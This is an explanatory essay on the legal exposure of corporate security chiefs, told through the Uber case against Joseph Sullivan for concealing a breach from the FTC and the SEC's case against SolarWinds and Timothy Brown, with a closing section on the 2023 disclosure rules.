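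A direct test would compare breaches across companies with each combination of CISO access to the board and directors' expertise in technology. Since nearly all CISOs now brief the board, the useful measure of access is whether they can meet directors alone. Changes in board membership would also help separate the effects of access and expertise. If a company's only expert director retired on a date set years earlier and the CISO's access stayed the same, a later change in how the company handled security would be hard to attribute to access.

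## Concealing a breach: the conviction of Uber's security chief

In October 2022 a jury in San Francisco convicted Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former CSO, of two felonies for concealing a data theft from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC, which enforces US consumer protection law, was investigating Uber's security when he concealed it. Sullivan was probably the first security executive to face criminal charges for mishandling a breach, according to Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023).

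The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld both convictions in an opinion by Judge Margaret McKeown, which the court amended on November 12, 2025. The *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* contains that opinion, along with an order and jury instructions by the trial judge, William Orrick. An appeals court must read the evidence in the light most favorable to the prosecution when deciding whether it supports a conviction. The opinion therefore describes events as the jury could have found them, and Sullivan still disputes parts of that account.

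### Two breaches and one investigation

In 2014 a hacker found a digital key to Uber's storage on Amazon Web Services. The key was in code on a public page of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. The hacker used the key to download data on about 50,000 drivers, according to the Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2022), in which Uber admitted the facts.

The FTC began to investigate after Uber disclosed this breach. In April 2015 Uber hired Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, as its first CSO. The next month the FTC sent Uber written questions about "any Breach or suspected breach", asking when Uber had learned of each one, what data the intruders had taken and whom Uber had told. The FTC defined a breach as unauthorized access to Uber's systems or to personal information. Its questions covered the period from January 2014 until Uber had fully answered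 them, so they also applied to any new breach during the investigation.

Sullivan played a large part in Uber's response. He gave FTC staff a presentation on security and supervised the preparation of at least two of Uber's official statements. In August 2016 he also became deputy general counsel. On November 4, 2016, he testified under oath on subjects including Uber's data storage on Amazon and its use of encryption.

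Ten days later he received an email from someone who claimed to have copied Uber's database. Two hackers had used stolen login details to enter Uber's private GitHub account, found another Amazon key there and downloaded unencrypted data. The security team cut off the hackers' access within hours and confirmed the theft within about a day. The hackers had taken about 57 million user records and 600,000 driver's license numbers.

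Sullivan told one subordinate, "This can't get out." In the team's shared log of its response, he wrote that the breach "may also play very badly based on previous assertions". A witness understood "previous assertions" to mean Uber's assertions to the FTC. Another entry recorded that Sullivan had just testified on the subject.

### The payment and the false agreement

Sullivan asked Craig Clark, a company lawyer who reported to him, "How can we fit this into bug bounty?" A bug-bounty program pays outside researchers to find and report security flaws. Clark theorized that Uber could treat the hackers as its employees or agents and so avoid its duties to disclose the breach. According to Clark, Sullivan then said they would treat it as a bug bounty. This label could also have affected Uber's answers to the FTC, whose definition of a breach depended on whether the access was unauthorized.

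Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin in December 2016, and they signed a non-disclosure agreement under false names. They promised to keep the matter secret and to hand over or destroy what they had, and falsely stated that they had not taken or stored any data. Clark testified that the false statement was Sullivan's idea and that when he pointed out the error, Sullivan said it would stay. Uber identified the hackers in January 2017 and had them sign again under their real names.

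Sullivan told Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, that the hackers had signed. He did not tell the general counsel, but told other employees that he had. He also did not correct Uber's earlier statements to the FTC that its data stored on Amazon was encrypted, and he approved new statements saying the same, even though the theft had shown that some of the data was not encrypted.

The FTC reached a proposed settlement with Uber without learning of the second breach. WSGR Data Advisor's *FTC Reissuing Expanded Data Security Settlement with Uber* (2018) dates the settlement to August 2017. The Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges* (2022) dates it to the summer of 2016, but that must be a mistake, because the second breach had not yet happened then.

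Dara Khosrowshahi became chief executive in the fall of 2017. Sullivan told him about the incident but said falsely that the hackers had not downloaded any data. He also misstated when Uber had paid them, and left out how much it had paid and how large the breach was. When Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, he fired Sullivan and made the breach public in November 2017. In April 2018, the FTC withdrew its settlement and proposed a stricter one.

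### The defense's version

In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Sullivan's lawyers Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello asked the Supreme Court to review the case. They present the same events as a security chief "doing his job". They say Kalanick approved the payment and 31 other employees knew of the incident as it unfolded, including two in-house lawyers, one of whom managed the FTC matter. They also say the legal department, not Sullivan, ran Uber's response to the FTC and decided which incidents to disclose.

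They add that Uber had already handled more than 100 reports through the program without giving the FTC the details, and that the FTC never asked about them. The FTC's former lead lawyer on the case testified that the program "wasn't particularly relevant" to the investigation. Nobody spread the stolen data, and the security team documented its work thoroughly.

The Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years' Probation* (2023) says that Sullivan withheld information about the breach from all the lawyers handling or overseeing the FTC investigation, but the appeals court found only that he had not told the general counsel.

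The number of people who knew makes it less plausible that Sullivan hid the breach alone, but it does not show that his own part was innocent, because several people can conceal something together. The FTC never asked about bug bounties, but that does not help his case much, because it had asked in writing about breaches.

The payment was also much larger than the program's ordinary ones. In its first 100 days, the program paid just over $345,000 for more than 160 flaws, or about $2,200 each. The hackers received about 46 times that average and ten times the program's usual maximum of $10,000.

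### The elements of obstruction

The first charge was obstruction of an agency proceeding, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury had to find three elements beyond a reasonable doubt.

| Element | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| A proceeding was pending before a federal agency | The FTC had been investigating Uber since 2015 and was still doing so |
| Sullivan knew about it | He testified to the FTC ten days before he learned of the second breach |
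| He intentionally and corruptly tried to influence, obstruct or impede it | His remarks about secrecy and about Uber's earlier statements to the FTC; his use of the bug-bounty program; the payment; the false agreement |

"Corruptly" means with an improper purpose, and the statute's definition includes making a misleading statement and withholding information. Judge Orrick told the jurors that obstruction did not have to be Sullivan's only or main aim, as long as it was a substantial one, and that they did not have to find that he had succeeded.

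The rule about aims mattered because some evidence pointed to another motive. A lawyer who worked for Uber at the time testified that Sullivan had described the payment as a way to avoid embarrassing the company. Judge Orrick held that jurors could still infer that Sullivan wanted to avoid publicity because it would draw further attention from the FTC.

The payment alone would have been weak evidence, because a company might pay thieves to protect its customers. The false wording in the agreement is harder to explain innocently. The promise to destroy the data protected Uber's customers, but the statement that the hackers had never taken any only made the document misleading to later readers.

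### The elements of misprision

Misprision of a felony carries up to three years in prison. The defendant must have taken an active step to hide someone else's crime, not just stayed silent about it.

| Element | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Someone committed a federal felony | One hacker's testimony and guilty plea; the use of stolen login details |
| Sullivan knew what they had done | By November 15, 2016 he knew that an unauthorized person had got into Uber's accounts |
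| He knew that it was a felony | He had prosecuted computer crime and had signed a plea agreement that gave a maximum sentence of five years |
| He did not tell the federal authorities | Uber told them only in November 2017, under its new chief executive |
| He took an active step to conceal the felony | The payment, and the hackers' promise not to tell anyone |

The hackers, Vasile Mereacre and Brandon Glover, both pleaded guilty in 2019, and Mereacre testified at Sullivan's trial that they had downloaded the data, according to Sidley's *White Collar* (2022). Sullivan objected that showing the jury Mereacre's plea agreement was unfair to him. The appeals court disagreed, because the plea agreement contained no claim about what Sullivan believed and helped prove that the hackers had committed a felony.

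For the third element, the prosecution had to show Sullivan knew that the maximum sentence for the data theft was more than a year. This depended on his unusual career, since he had been a founding member of a federal prosecutors' unit on computer hacking. Many CISOs would recognize a data theft as a crime without knowing the maximum sentence, and prosecutors would not have the same evidence against one who had spent a whole career in engineering.

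### Why the agreement came too late

The hackers' felony was accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it, which the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits. Sullivan argued that Uber had authorized the access afterward, through the non-disclosure agreement, so there was no felony for him to conceal.

The appeals court rejected this argument based on the wording of the law. "Without authorization" describes how a person "accesses" a computer, so the person must have permission at the time of access. The hackers had none, and a later document could not authorize their access retroactively.

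Judge McKeown added that if companies could grant permission retroactively, thieves could steal data, demand a ransom and insist on permission as part of the deal. The same rule might let a company withdraw permission retroactively, so that a researcher who had followed the rules could later become a criminal. Researchers would then have good reason to avoid bug-bounty programs.

Sullivan also argued that even if the agreement did not make the access lawful, he had reasonably believed that it did. A sincere mistake of that kind could have defeated the charge, because misprision requires full knowledge of the felony. Clark's testimony gave him some support. Clark had advised that Uber could properly treat the incident as an authorized bug bounty if it secured the data, made sure the hackers had not passed it on and obtained a non-disclosure agreement. He believed Uber had met these conditions.

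The court gave several reasons why the jury could reject this defense. By his own account, Sullivan believed the access was unauthorized when it happened, so he knew of the crime before anyone signed the agreement. An agreement meant to authorize the access would have described it accurately. A year later, Sullivan wrote to Khosrowshahi that an "unauthorized party" had gained access to Uber's data.

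Clark's advice was also weak protection for Sullivan because Clark worked for him, and a lawyer may find it hard to reject his boss's preferred solution. At his sentencing, Sullivan said he should have demanded that Clark bring in another lawyer, according to The Record's *Ex-Uber CSO given three-year probation sentence, avoids prison after guilty verdict* (2023).

### The nexus requirement

Sullivan's first main objection on appeal was that Orrick should have told the jury to look for a nexus, meaning a close enough connection between his conduct and the FTC's investigation. This requirement comes from *United States v. Aguilar*, a 1995 Supreme Court case about a related law on obstructing courts. Aguilar had lied to an FBI agent, hoping to thwart a grand jury. The Court held that this was not enough to convict him under that law, because the agent might never have testified to the grand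 jury.

To meet the requirement, the conduct must have the "natural and probable effect" of interfering with the proceeding, and the defendant must know that it is likely to interfere. The Supreme Court gave the example of a man who lies to his wife about where he was during a crime, thinking that the FBI might interview her and that she might repeat the lie. He intends to obstruct justice, but the connection is too remote to make him clearly guilty. The Court later applied the requirement to laws on withholding documents from official proceedings, in *Arthur Andersen* (2005), and on obstructing the tax authorities, in *Marinello* (2018).

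Appeals courts disagree about whether the nexus requirement also applies to the law used against Sullivan. In *Quattrone* (2006), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that it does. An investment banker had directed employees to delete files, and the court threw out his conviction because the jury instructions misstated the requirement. The Seventh Circuit, based in Chicago, also requires a nexus but has not ruled on how judges must explain it to juries. The Ninth Circuit had already held in *Bhagat* (2006) that the requirement does not apply, reasoning that *Aguilar* concerned obstructing a court, not an agency. The Sixth Circuit followed *Bhagat*.

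At Sullivan's trial, prosecutors opposed the instruction, and Orrick refused it because *Bhagat* bound him. The government changed its position in May 2024, during the appeal, and agreed that the law requires a nexus, but it still argued that the jury had not needed a separate instruction.

The appeals court upheld the conviction in three steps:

1. It could depart from *Bhagat* only if later Supreme Court decisions were "clearly irreconcilable" with it. They were not, because they concerned other laws and raised uncertainties that were absent here.
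2. The ordinary elements of obstruction already imply a nexus in a case like this one, with a single proceeding that the defendant knew about. A further instruction would only have repeated what the jury had heard.
3. The evidence was strong enough for a rational jury to find a nexus, whether that means a natural and probable effect or a looser relationship in time, causation or logic.

The second step is the least convincing. Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello (2026) object in *Reply Brief for Petitioner* that it confuses intent with likely effect. Suppose Marlow Freight's CISO asks a neighbor not to mention a data theft, hoping the FTC will never hear of it. If the neighbor was never going to talk to the FTC, the CISO intends to obstruct, but the request has no probable effect. A jury given the instructions from Sullivan's trial could convict the CISO without considering that difference.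 Orrick had also ruled that the law did not require a nexus, so it would be odd if his instructions conveyed one.

Still, a nexus instruction would probably not have saved Sullivan. Sauer, Duva and Laing (2026), in *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, point out that he authorized a false statement to the FTC about the security of Uber's data. A false statement made directly to an agency is far more likely to affect its work than a lie to someone who might not pass it on. As further evidence, the FTC withdrew its settlement and rewrote its complaint once it learned of the breach. Sullivan's lawyers reply that prosecutors never showed that he lied to the FTC or asked anyone else to. But according to the appeals court, he approved the new statements on encryption.

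Because the appeals court found no error in the instructions, it did not decide whether leaving out the nexus would have been harmless. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case (*Order List*, 2026). Its refusal does not endorse the lower court's reasoning or resolve the disagreement among the appeals courts.

Sauer and colleagues suggested that judges might now give clearer instructions anyway, because the government has changed its position. Swaminathan and colleagues answered that judges still need not mention a nexus under the Ninth Circuit's model instructions, last revised in March 2026. CISOs could therefore face different tests for the same conduct in San Francisco and New York.

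### The duty to disclose

Sullivan's second objection was that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC about the breach, because the FTC had sent its questions to Uber. He argued that silence alone could not justify a conviction. He wanted Orrick to tell the jury that withholding information counts as obstruction only if the defendant had a duty to disclose it.

Orrick refused for two reasons. First, Congress had defined "corruptly" to include withholding information, without mentioning a duty to disclose. Second, prosecutors had another theory, under a general law that punishes anyone who willfully causes an act that would be a crime if that person or someone else committed it directly. Under this theory, it was enough that Uber had a duty to disclose the breach and that Sullivan caused it not to.

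The Ninth Circuit had approved the same reasoning in *United States v. Singh* (2020). By leaving out information, Singh caused a political campaign to file false disclosure reports. The court held that he could be convicted even though the duty to report was the campaign's, because he was the one with criminal intent.

The jury in Sullivan's case could therefore have convicted him on either of two grounds:

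- He personally withheld the information. He argued that this ground was invalid unless he had a duty of his own.
- He caused Uber to withhold it. Sullivan accepted that Uber had a duty to disclose the breach and that this ground was legally valid.

An appeals court may have to set aside a verdict if one of the possible grounds for it is legally invalid, because the court cannot tell which ground the jury chose. But it can let the verdict stand if it is sure the jury would have convicted on the valid ground anyway.

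The Ninth Circuit held that any mistake in the jury instructions was harmless, without deciding whether the first ground was valid. To convict Sullivan of personally withholding the information, the jury had to find that he did so in order to obstruct an investigation of Uber. The court saw no realistic way for jurors to believe that without also believing that he had willfully caused Uber to break its duty.

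One difficulty with this reasoning is that Orrick had defined "willfully" for the second ground alone, as acting with knowledge that the conduct is unlawful. In theory, jurors could have thought that Sullivan had an improper purpose but did not know he was breaking the law. The misprision verdict makes that unlikely, because the same jurors found that he knew the hackers had committed a felony and that he took active steps to hide it. They also knew that he was a former prosecutor.

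Sullivan also argued that he could not have caused Uber to stay silent, because he had told Kalanick about the breach. The court replied that this argument did not cover everything he had withheld and had no legal basis. Telling a superior is therefore not a complete defense, at least when the superior also wants to keep the breach secret.

A CISO can therefore be guilty of obstruction even if only the company had to answer the agency's questions, but prosecutors must prove intent. A CISO who forgets to pass on a report, or who sincerely but wrongly thinks an incident is too minor to mention, has not willfully caused the company to withhold information.

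### The sentence

In May 2023 Orrick sentenced Sullivan to three years' probation, a $50,000 fine and 200 hours of community service. Prosecutors had asked for 15 months in prison. They argued that token sentences for executives "undermine respect for the law", according to KTVU's *Former Uber exec sentenced for covering up data breach* (2023).

Orrick said that Sullivan "got a break" because the case was "such an unusual one-off", Axios reported. The prosecutor could not name similar cases that had ended in prison, and the stolen data had not spread beyond the hackers. But Orrick also called the harm to the FTC and the public "very real" and warned that he would send the next such defendant to prison, even one with "the character of Pope Francis".

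Judge Orrick had received 186 letters about the case. Some security chiefs wrote that they would be afraid to do their jobs if he imprisoned Sullivan, but Orrick doubted that they understood the facts.

Orrick helped the defense in May by saying that the non-disclosure agreement "wasn't an act of a coverup" but part of solving the problem. Swaminathan and colleagues argue that this remark rejected the prosecution's central theory. In January, however, he had held that the jury could treat the payment and the agreement as concealment. The two positions are compatible, because in January he was asking what a rational juror could conclude and in May he was giving his own opinion. The agreement may have kept the data safe and also kept the FTC uninformed. Even if it was not a coverup, Sullivan had still failed to tell the FTC about the breach and had approved false statements about encryption.

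### What happened to the others at Uber

Uber itself avoided prosecution. In July 2022 it admitted responsibility for what its staff had done, and prosecutors agreed not to charge it if it met conditions that included helping them in the case against Sullivan. They agreed partly because the new management had promptly disclosed the breach, spent money on compliance and security, and dismissed two of the people who had led the response.

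In September 2018 Uber settled with all 50 states and the District of Columbia for $148 million, SecurityWeek reported. Its revised settlement with the FTC requires it to maintain a privacy program for 20 years, with outside assessments every two years. Uber must also tell the FTC about any breach of consumers' data that it has to report to another US government body.

Prosecutors did not charge Kalanick. According to The Record, Orrick called him "at least as culpable as Mr. Sullivan" and asked why he had not been charged, but the prosecutor declined to answer. Kalanick wrote a letter supporting Sullivan but did not testify at the trial. Clark testified, and his evidence helped both sides. Prosecutors do not appear to have charged Clark or the other in-house lawyer who, according to the defense, knew of the breach.

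Why only Sullivan stood trial is a fair question, but it is separate from whether he was guilty. The public record also contains more evidence against him than against the others. He had testified to the FTC, edited the false agreement, approved statements about encryption and misled the new chief executive. Kalanick's approval of the payment would not by itself prove that he knew what the FTC had asked or that the agreement was false.

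### Three changes to the facts

The ruling depends heavily on Sullivan's circumstances. Changing one of them at a time shows how far it might reach.

| Change | Obstruction of an agency proceeding | Misprision of a felony |
|---|---|---|
| No agency is investigating the company | No | Still possible |
| The CISO tells the general counsel everything | Possible, but harder to prove | Still possible |
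| A researcher makes a genuine bug-bounty report | Unlikely, unless someone misleads the agency | No, if the researcher had permission at the time |

If the FTC had not been investigating Uber, the obstruction charge against Sullivan would have failed because there would have been no pending proceeding to obstruct. But if he had still paid the hackers for their silence and had them sign a false statement, he could have been charged on the same evidence with misprision, which does not require a proceeding.

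Prosecutors might also have considered another law, against falsifying or concealing records, which carries up to 20 years in prison. It covers falsifying documents in "contemplation" of a federal investigation, so it can apply before an investigation begins. A CISO could be at risk under it for having a false agreement drawn up to mislead a future investigator, but not for fixing the flaw and keeping accurate records. Even in that second case, the company might still have to notify the people affected.

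If Sullivan had told the general counsel everything, including the theft of data and his worry about his testimony, and the general counsel had then decided not to inform the FTC, prosecutors would have struggled to show that Sullivan caused Uber's silence. His openness would also have been evidence that he had no improper purpose. But he would have lost most of this protection if he had then approved statements to the FTC that he knew were false.

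Telling the general counsel would not by itself have defeated a misprision charge either, because the law requires a person who conceals a felony to report it to a judge or another public authority, and a company's lawyer is not one. If the general counsel had advised that Uber could lawfully keep the matter private, that advice would have helped Sullivan more than Clark's did, because the general counsel did not work for him. But it would have helped little if Sullivan had left out the facts that made the incident a crime.

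Finally, suppose a researcher had found the Amazon key while following the rules of Uber's program, reported it without copying any personal data and accepted a reward. The appeals court expressly left open whether a bug-bounty program can give researchers permission in advance. If it can, the researcher would have committed no felony, and Sullivan would have had none to conceal. The access would probably not count as a breach under the FTC's definition either, because it would have been authorized. A promise of confidentiality would then be an ordinary term of the program.

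The case is harder when a well-meaning researcher goes too far, for example by downloading a whole database to prove that a flaw is real. If the program's rules forbid this, the company cannot make the download lawful by forgiving it later, but it can still pay the researcher and decide not to report the download to the police. The CISO's legal risk begins when the company describes the incident falsely, or when an agency has asked about unauthorized access and the CISO helps keep the download out of the answer.

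## Misleading statements about security: the SEC's case against SolarWinds and its security chief

On October 30, 2023, the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, and accused them of misleading investors about the company's security. Uber's security chief had broken the law by hiding a breach from a regulator, whereas the case against Brown was mostly about what SolarWinds had told the public before it discovered that intruders had tampered with its software. It was a civil case, so Brown did not face prison.

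Before this case, the SEC had never sued a cybersecurity professional individually, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. It was also the SEC's first charge of intentional fraud over cybersecurity disclosures, according to *SDNY Court Deals Blow to SEC Cyber Enforcement* by Paul, Weiss, a law firm that had filed a brief supporting SolarWinds and Brown on behalf of former government officials.

### The Sunburst attack

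SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and government bodies use to monitor their networks. Intruders broke into SolarWinds' network and inserted malicious code, later named Sunburst, into Orion updates that the company released between March and June 2020. The US government attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Up to 18,000 customers installed an infected update, which gave the intruders a possible way into their systems. The intruders used that access against far fewer of them, including nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The security company FireEye, itself a victim, found the code and told SolarWinds on December 12, 2020. SolarWinds announced the attack two days later.

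### The website and the internal record

In 2017 SolarWinds posted a "Security Statement" on its website, mainly to answer questions from customers. It described how the company controlled access to its systems, managed passwords, monitored its network and developed software, and which security framework it followed. Brown, then vice president of security and architecture, was largely responsible for the page. He did not become CISO until 2021.

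According to NYU Law's summary of the complaint, the SEC alleged that SolarWinds and Brown "defrauded" investors and customers from October 2018, when the company returned to the stock market, until January 2021. The SEC expanded its allegations in February 2024 with an amended complaint, in which it contrasted the Security Statement with the company's own records.

| Subject | Security Statement | Internal record, as the SEC described it |
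|---|---|---|
| Access | People could reach sensitive data only if their jobs required it, a principle called least privilege | Documents recorded that the company did not follow least privilege as a best practice, and in 2019 Brown's own presentation called access to critical systems "inappropriate" |
| Passwords | The company's password practices enforced complex passwords | In 2019 an outside researcher warned that the password to a server used to distribute SolarWinds software, "solarwinds123", was publicly available online |
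| Standards | The company followed the Cybersecurity Framework of NIST, the US standards agency | A 2019 assessment found that the company had a program or practice in place for only 21 of 325 security controls |

The last pair is the weakest. The 325 controls came from a more demanding list for companies that sell cloud services to the federal government. The Cybersecurity Framework is a method companies use to assess and improve their own security. SolarWinds argued that the SEC had confused the two, and a company could follow the framework while lacking most of the controls on the list.

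In 2018 a SolarWinds network engineer warned that staff could connect to the company's network from devices the company did not manage. The engineer wrote that an attacker who used this gap could "basically do whatever without us detecting it until it's too late". The SEC alleged that the intruders behind Sunburst first entered through this gap in January 2019.

The SEC did not need this link to the attack in order to prove fraud, because SolarWinds' claims about access, if false, were false before anyone exploited the weakness.

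### What securities fraud requires

To win on its main fraud charge, the SEC had to prove three things about a statement connected with the buying or selling of securities:

1. The statement was false, or misleading because of what it left out.
2. The false or missing information was material.
3. The defendant acted with scienter, which is intent to deceive or recklessness.

Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court also describes it as information that would significantly alter the "total mix" available to investors. For an event that may or may not happen, such as a merger or a serious attack, the Court weighs how likely it is against how much it would matter:

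expected effect = probability × size of the effect

Suppose Marlow Freight, a company worth $300 million, finds an intruder in its network. If there is a 2% chance that the intruder will stop its trucks, which would cost $50 million, the expected loss is $1 million. If the chance is 60%, the expected loss is $30 million, a tenth of the company's value, and investors would almost certainly want to know. But courts do not apply a fixed numerical threshold, and even the $1 million expected loss could be material if the attack exposed another serious problem.

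Recklessness is much worse than carelessness, and means ignoring a danger of misleading people that the defendant knew about or that was too obvious to miss. If Marlow's CISO reads a report that most updates take six months, then immediately approves a claim that the company updates every server within a week, a jury could easily find scienter. If the report never reached the CISO, the claim is still false, but scienter is much harder to show. The SEC can bring some fraud charges for mere negligence, though not under the main provision.

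Unlike investors who sue for their losses, the SEC doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on the statement or lost money because of it.

The SEC accused Brown of committing fraud himself and of aiding and abetting SolarWinds' violations. Aiding and abetting means knowingly or recklessly giving substantial help to someone else's violation, so those claims could succeed only if SolarWinds had committed the violations.

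### The ruling of July 2024

SolarWinds and Brown asked the court to dismiss the case before trial. At that stage, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. Judge Paul Engelmayer, a federal trial judge in New York, therefore did not decide whether Brown had actually deceived anyone. His ruling, published as 741 F. Supp. 3d 37, dismissed all but one part of the case.

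| SEC's claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud in the Security Statement | Survived against both defendants | Specific claims about access and passwords contradicted what Brown allegedly knew |
| Fraud in press releases, blog posts and podcasts | Dismissed | The statements were too general for investors to rely on |
| Misleading risk warnings in SEC filings before the attack became known | Dismissed | The filings already warned of serious attacks |
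| Misleading announcements in December 2020 | Dismissed | They conveyed how serious the attack was, at an early stage of the investigation |
| Inadequate internal accounting controls | Dismissed | The law concerns financial accounting |
| Inadequate disclosure controls | Dismissed | Misjudging individual incidents does not prove that the system was defective |

### Why the Security Statement claim survived

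Engelmayer found that the SEC had plausibly alleged that SolarWinds's statements on at least two subjects, access controls and passwords, were false. The statements described existing, verifiable practices, and the alleged gaps were widespread and long-lasting. These two subjects were enough to support the claim, so it did not depend on the weaker comparison about the NIST framework.

The defendants argued that the page was for customers, not investors. Engelmayer rejected this because the page was on the company's public website, where anyone deciding whether to buy shares could read it. He also readily accepted that the page was material to investors. SolarWinds sold software to customers who cared a great deal about security, so an investor would want to know if the company's own access controls were poor.

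The allegations about Brown's state of mind were strong because he was responsible for the Security Statement and had received or written internal reports that contradicted it. The SEC did not have to combine one employee's knowledge with another's words. The company's scienter followed from Brown's, because courts can generally attribute to a company the knowledge of a senior employee who speaks for it.

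This reasoning would not cover every security chief. If Marlow's marketing department wrote a false page about security and the CISO never saw it, the CISO would not have made the statement or known of it. A CISO who knew the page was false and kept sending it to customers would be in much more danger, even without having written it.

### Why vaguer statements were safe

Brown had also promoted the company's security in blog posts and podcasts, and SolarWinds had done so in press releases. They said, for example, that the company was committed to high security standards. Engelmayer treated such claims as puffery, the legal term for praise so general that no reasonable investor would rely on it.

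The SEC also objected to the risk warnings in SolarWinds' filings to investors. It argued that they were generic, and that the company should have revised them after two customers (a part of the Justice Department and the security company Palo Alto Networks) reported suspicious activity involving Orion in 2020. When Palo Alto asked whether SolarWinds had seen anything similar before, a SolarWinds employee replied that it had not, and then messaged a colleague, "Well I just lied", according to the SEC.

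Even so, Engelmayer found the warnings adequate. They told investors in strong terms that attackers might breach SolarWinds' systems and products and that the company might not be able to prevent or detect it. In his view, two incidents did not make those warnings misleading, especially since SolarWinds had investigated them without finding the cause. The employee's alleged lie was to another company and did not change what investors had read in the filings.

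Engelmayer also saw a danger in demanding more detail, because a company that described its weaknesses exactly would help attackers.

The two halves of the ruling are consistent, but together they give companies a reason to be vague. "We require complex passwords on all systems" is more useful to a customer choosing software than "We take security seriously", which is almost impossible to prove false. But the specific claim exposes the company to a lawsuit if it isn't true. A cautious company could respond by deleting that claim, which is cheaper than improving its passwords.

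### The announcement of the attack

On December 14, 2020, SolarWinds told investors on Form 8-K that attackers had inserted a vulnerability into Orion. The company said the vulnerability could allow an attacker to compromise a customer's server, and that it was still investigating whether anyone had successfully done so. The SEC argued that this was misleading because SolarWinds already knew attackers had used the vulnerability against FireEye and the two customers that had complained earlier.

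This objection was reasonable in principle, because a company can mislead investors by describing something it knows has happened as only a possibility. But Engelmayer considered the announcement as a whole. SolarWinds had disclosed that up to 18,000 customers might have installed the infected software, that the attack was highly sophisticated and probably the work of a foreign state, and that Orion brought in nearly half of its revenue. The company had learned of the malicious code only two days before the announcement.

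Investors understood that the news was bad. The company's shares fell more than 16% that day and about another 8% the next. Engelmayer concluded that the SEC was relying on hindsight and speculation.

A company that wrote the same words two months later, after completing its investigation, would have a weaker defense. In October 2024, three months after the ruling, the SEC settled with Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast, four companies that the Sunburst attackers had targeted. Unisys paid $4 million and the others about $1 million each, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC found that Unisys had described cybersecurity risks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions in which attackers had taken gigabytes of data. No judge tested these findings, and two of the five commissioners objected to the cases.

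### Accounting controls and disclosure controls

The SEC's most ambitious claim relied on a 1977 law that Congress passed after companies hid bribes in their books. The law requires public companies to have "internal accounting controls" that, among other things, allow access to assets only with management's authorization. The SEC argued that source code and servers are assets, and that letting intruders reach them was therefore a failure of accounting controls.

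If this theory had succeeded, the SEC could have sued companies for weak security even if they had never made a misleading statement. Brown could have been liable for helping to cause the weakness. A month before the ruling, the printing and marketing company R.R. Donnelley paid about $2.1 million to settle a case that relied partly on the same theory.

Engelmayer held that the word "accounting" limits the requirement to financial controls, such as those a company uses to record transactions correctly and compare its records with what it owns. The requirement therefore does not cover password security. He also pointed out that almost anything valuable is an asset, so the SEC's reading would have let it regulate the padlocks on storage sheds.

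The claim about disclosure controls had a firmer legal basis but weaker factual support. Public companies must have procedures for getting important information to the people who decide what to disclose. SolarWinds' staff gave each security incident a severity score and sent those above a certain score to senior executives. The SEC alleged that staff had scored the two customers' reports too low, so the executives never considered disclosing them.

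Engelmayer held that a sound system can still produce wrong decisions, and that the SEC had not identified a flaw in the system's design or shown frequent errors. If Marlow's staff scored 98 of 100 incidents correctly and underrated two, those two mistakes would not prove that the scoring system was inadequate, though two mistakes out of three might. The SEC could therefore bring this claim again with better facts, so its rejection protects companies less than the rejection of the accounting claim does.

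With both claims gone, Brown could no longer be liable for aiding them. Only the fraud claims based on the Security Statement remained.

### From settlement to dismissal

On July 2, 2025, the two sides told the court that they had reached a settlement in principle. They asked for time to finish the paperwork and for the SEC's commissioners to decide whether to approve the settlement. The court extended the deadline three times in September and October, according to the lawyer Skeath. On November 20, 2025, instead of settling, the SEC and the defendants filed a *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025), which ended the case with prejudice.

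"With prejudice" means the SEC cannot sue SolarWinds or Brown again over the conduct in the amended complaint. Neither side paid the other anything. The defendants gave up any right to recover their legal costs from the government and released the SEC and its staff from claims over the case. Brown received no penalty or ban, but he never had a trial at which he could clear his name.

In its announcement, the SEC (2025) called the dismissal an "exercise of its discretion" that "does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position on any other case". The stipulation also cites the July 2024 ruling as a reason, although that ruling was 16 months old by then and the SEC had kept litigating since.

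McGuireWoods suggests two explanations. The SEC may have doubted that it could prove at trial that the Security Statement was fraudulent, since SolarWinds had published evidence that it believed refuted the claim. Or the SEC's new leadership may have wanted a different approach to cybersecurity. The timing fits the second explanation, since the SEC's leadership changed in 2025. But both could be true, because new leaders who disliked this type of case would have had less reason to risk losing it.

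### What the dismissal leaves standing

The July 2024 ruling still stands after the dismissal, and the parties did not ask Engelmayer to withdraw it. Other judges can follow it, but none has to, because it comes from a trial court and no appeals court reviewed it. Defendants can cite the parts that helped SolarWinds to argue that accounting controls do not include cybersecurity, and plaintiffs can cite the part that hurt it to argue that a security chief may commit fraud through a page on the company's website.

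No court has decided whether Brown committed fraud. Engelmayer had assumed that the SEC's allegations were true, and the case ended before the SEC had to prove them.

Investors can also sue security chiefs, even if the SEC decides not to. In a class action that SolarWinds investors brought in Texas, another federal judge ruled in 2022 that fraud claims could proceed against both the company and Brown, again partly because of the Security Statement. SolarWinds settled the case for $26 million.

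That decision could also be temporary. McGuireWoods warns that a future administration may take a different view and could still bring cases over decisions that companies make today. The SEC generally has five years to seek financial penalties. If Marlow posted a false statement about its security in December 2026, the SEC could seek penalties over it until late 2031, nearly three years after the next president takes office.

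### The 2023 disclosure rules

The events at SolarWinds took place before the SEC adopted its current cybersecurity rules in July 2023. Neither the ruling nor the dismissal decided anything about those rules.

Item 1.05 of Form 8-K requires a company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. It must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its actual or likely effect on the company, but it can leave out technical details that would hamper its response. The company may wait longer if the US attorney general finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

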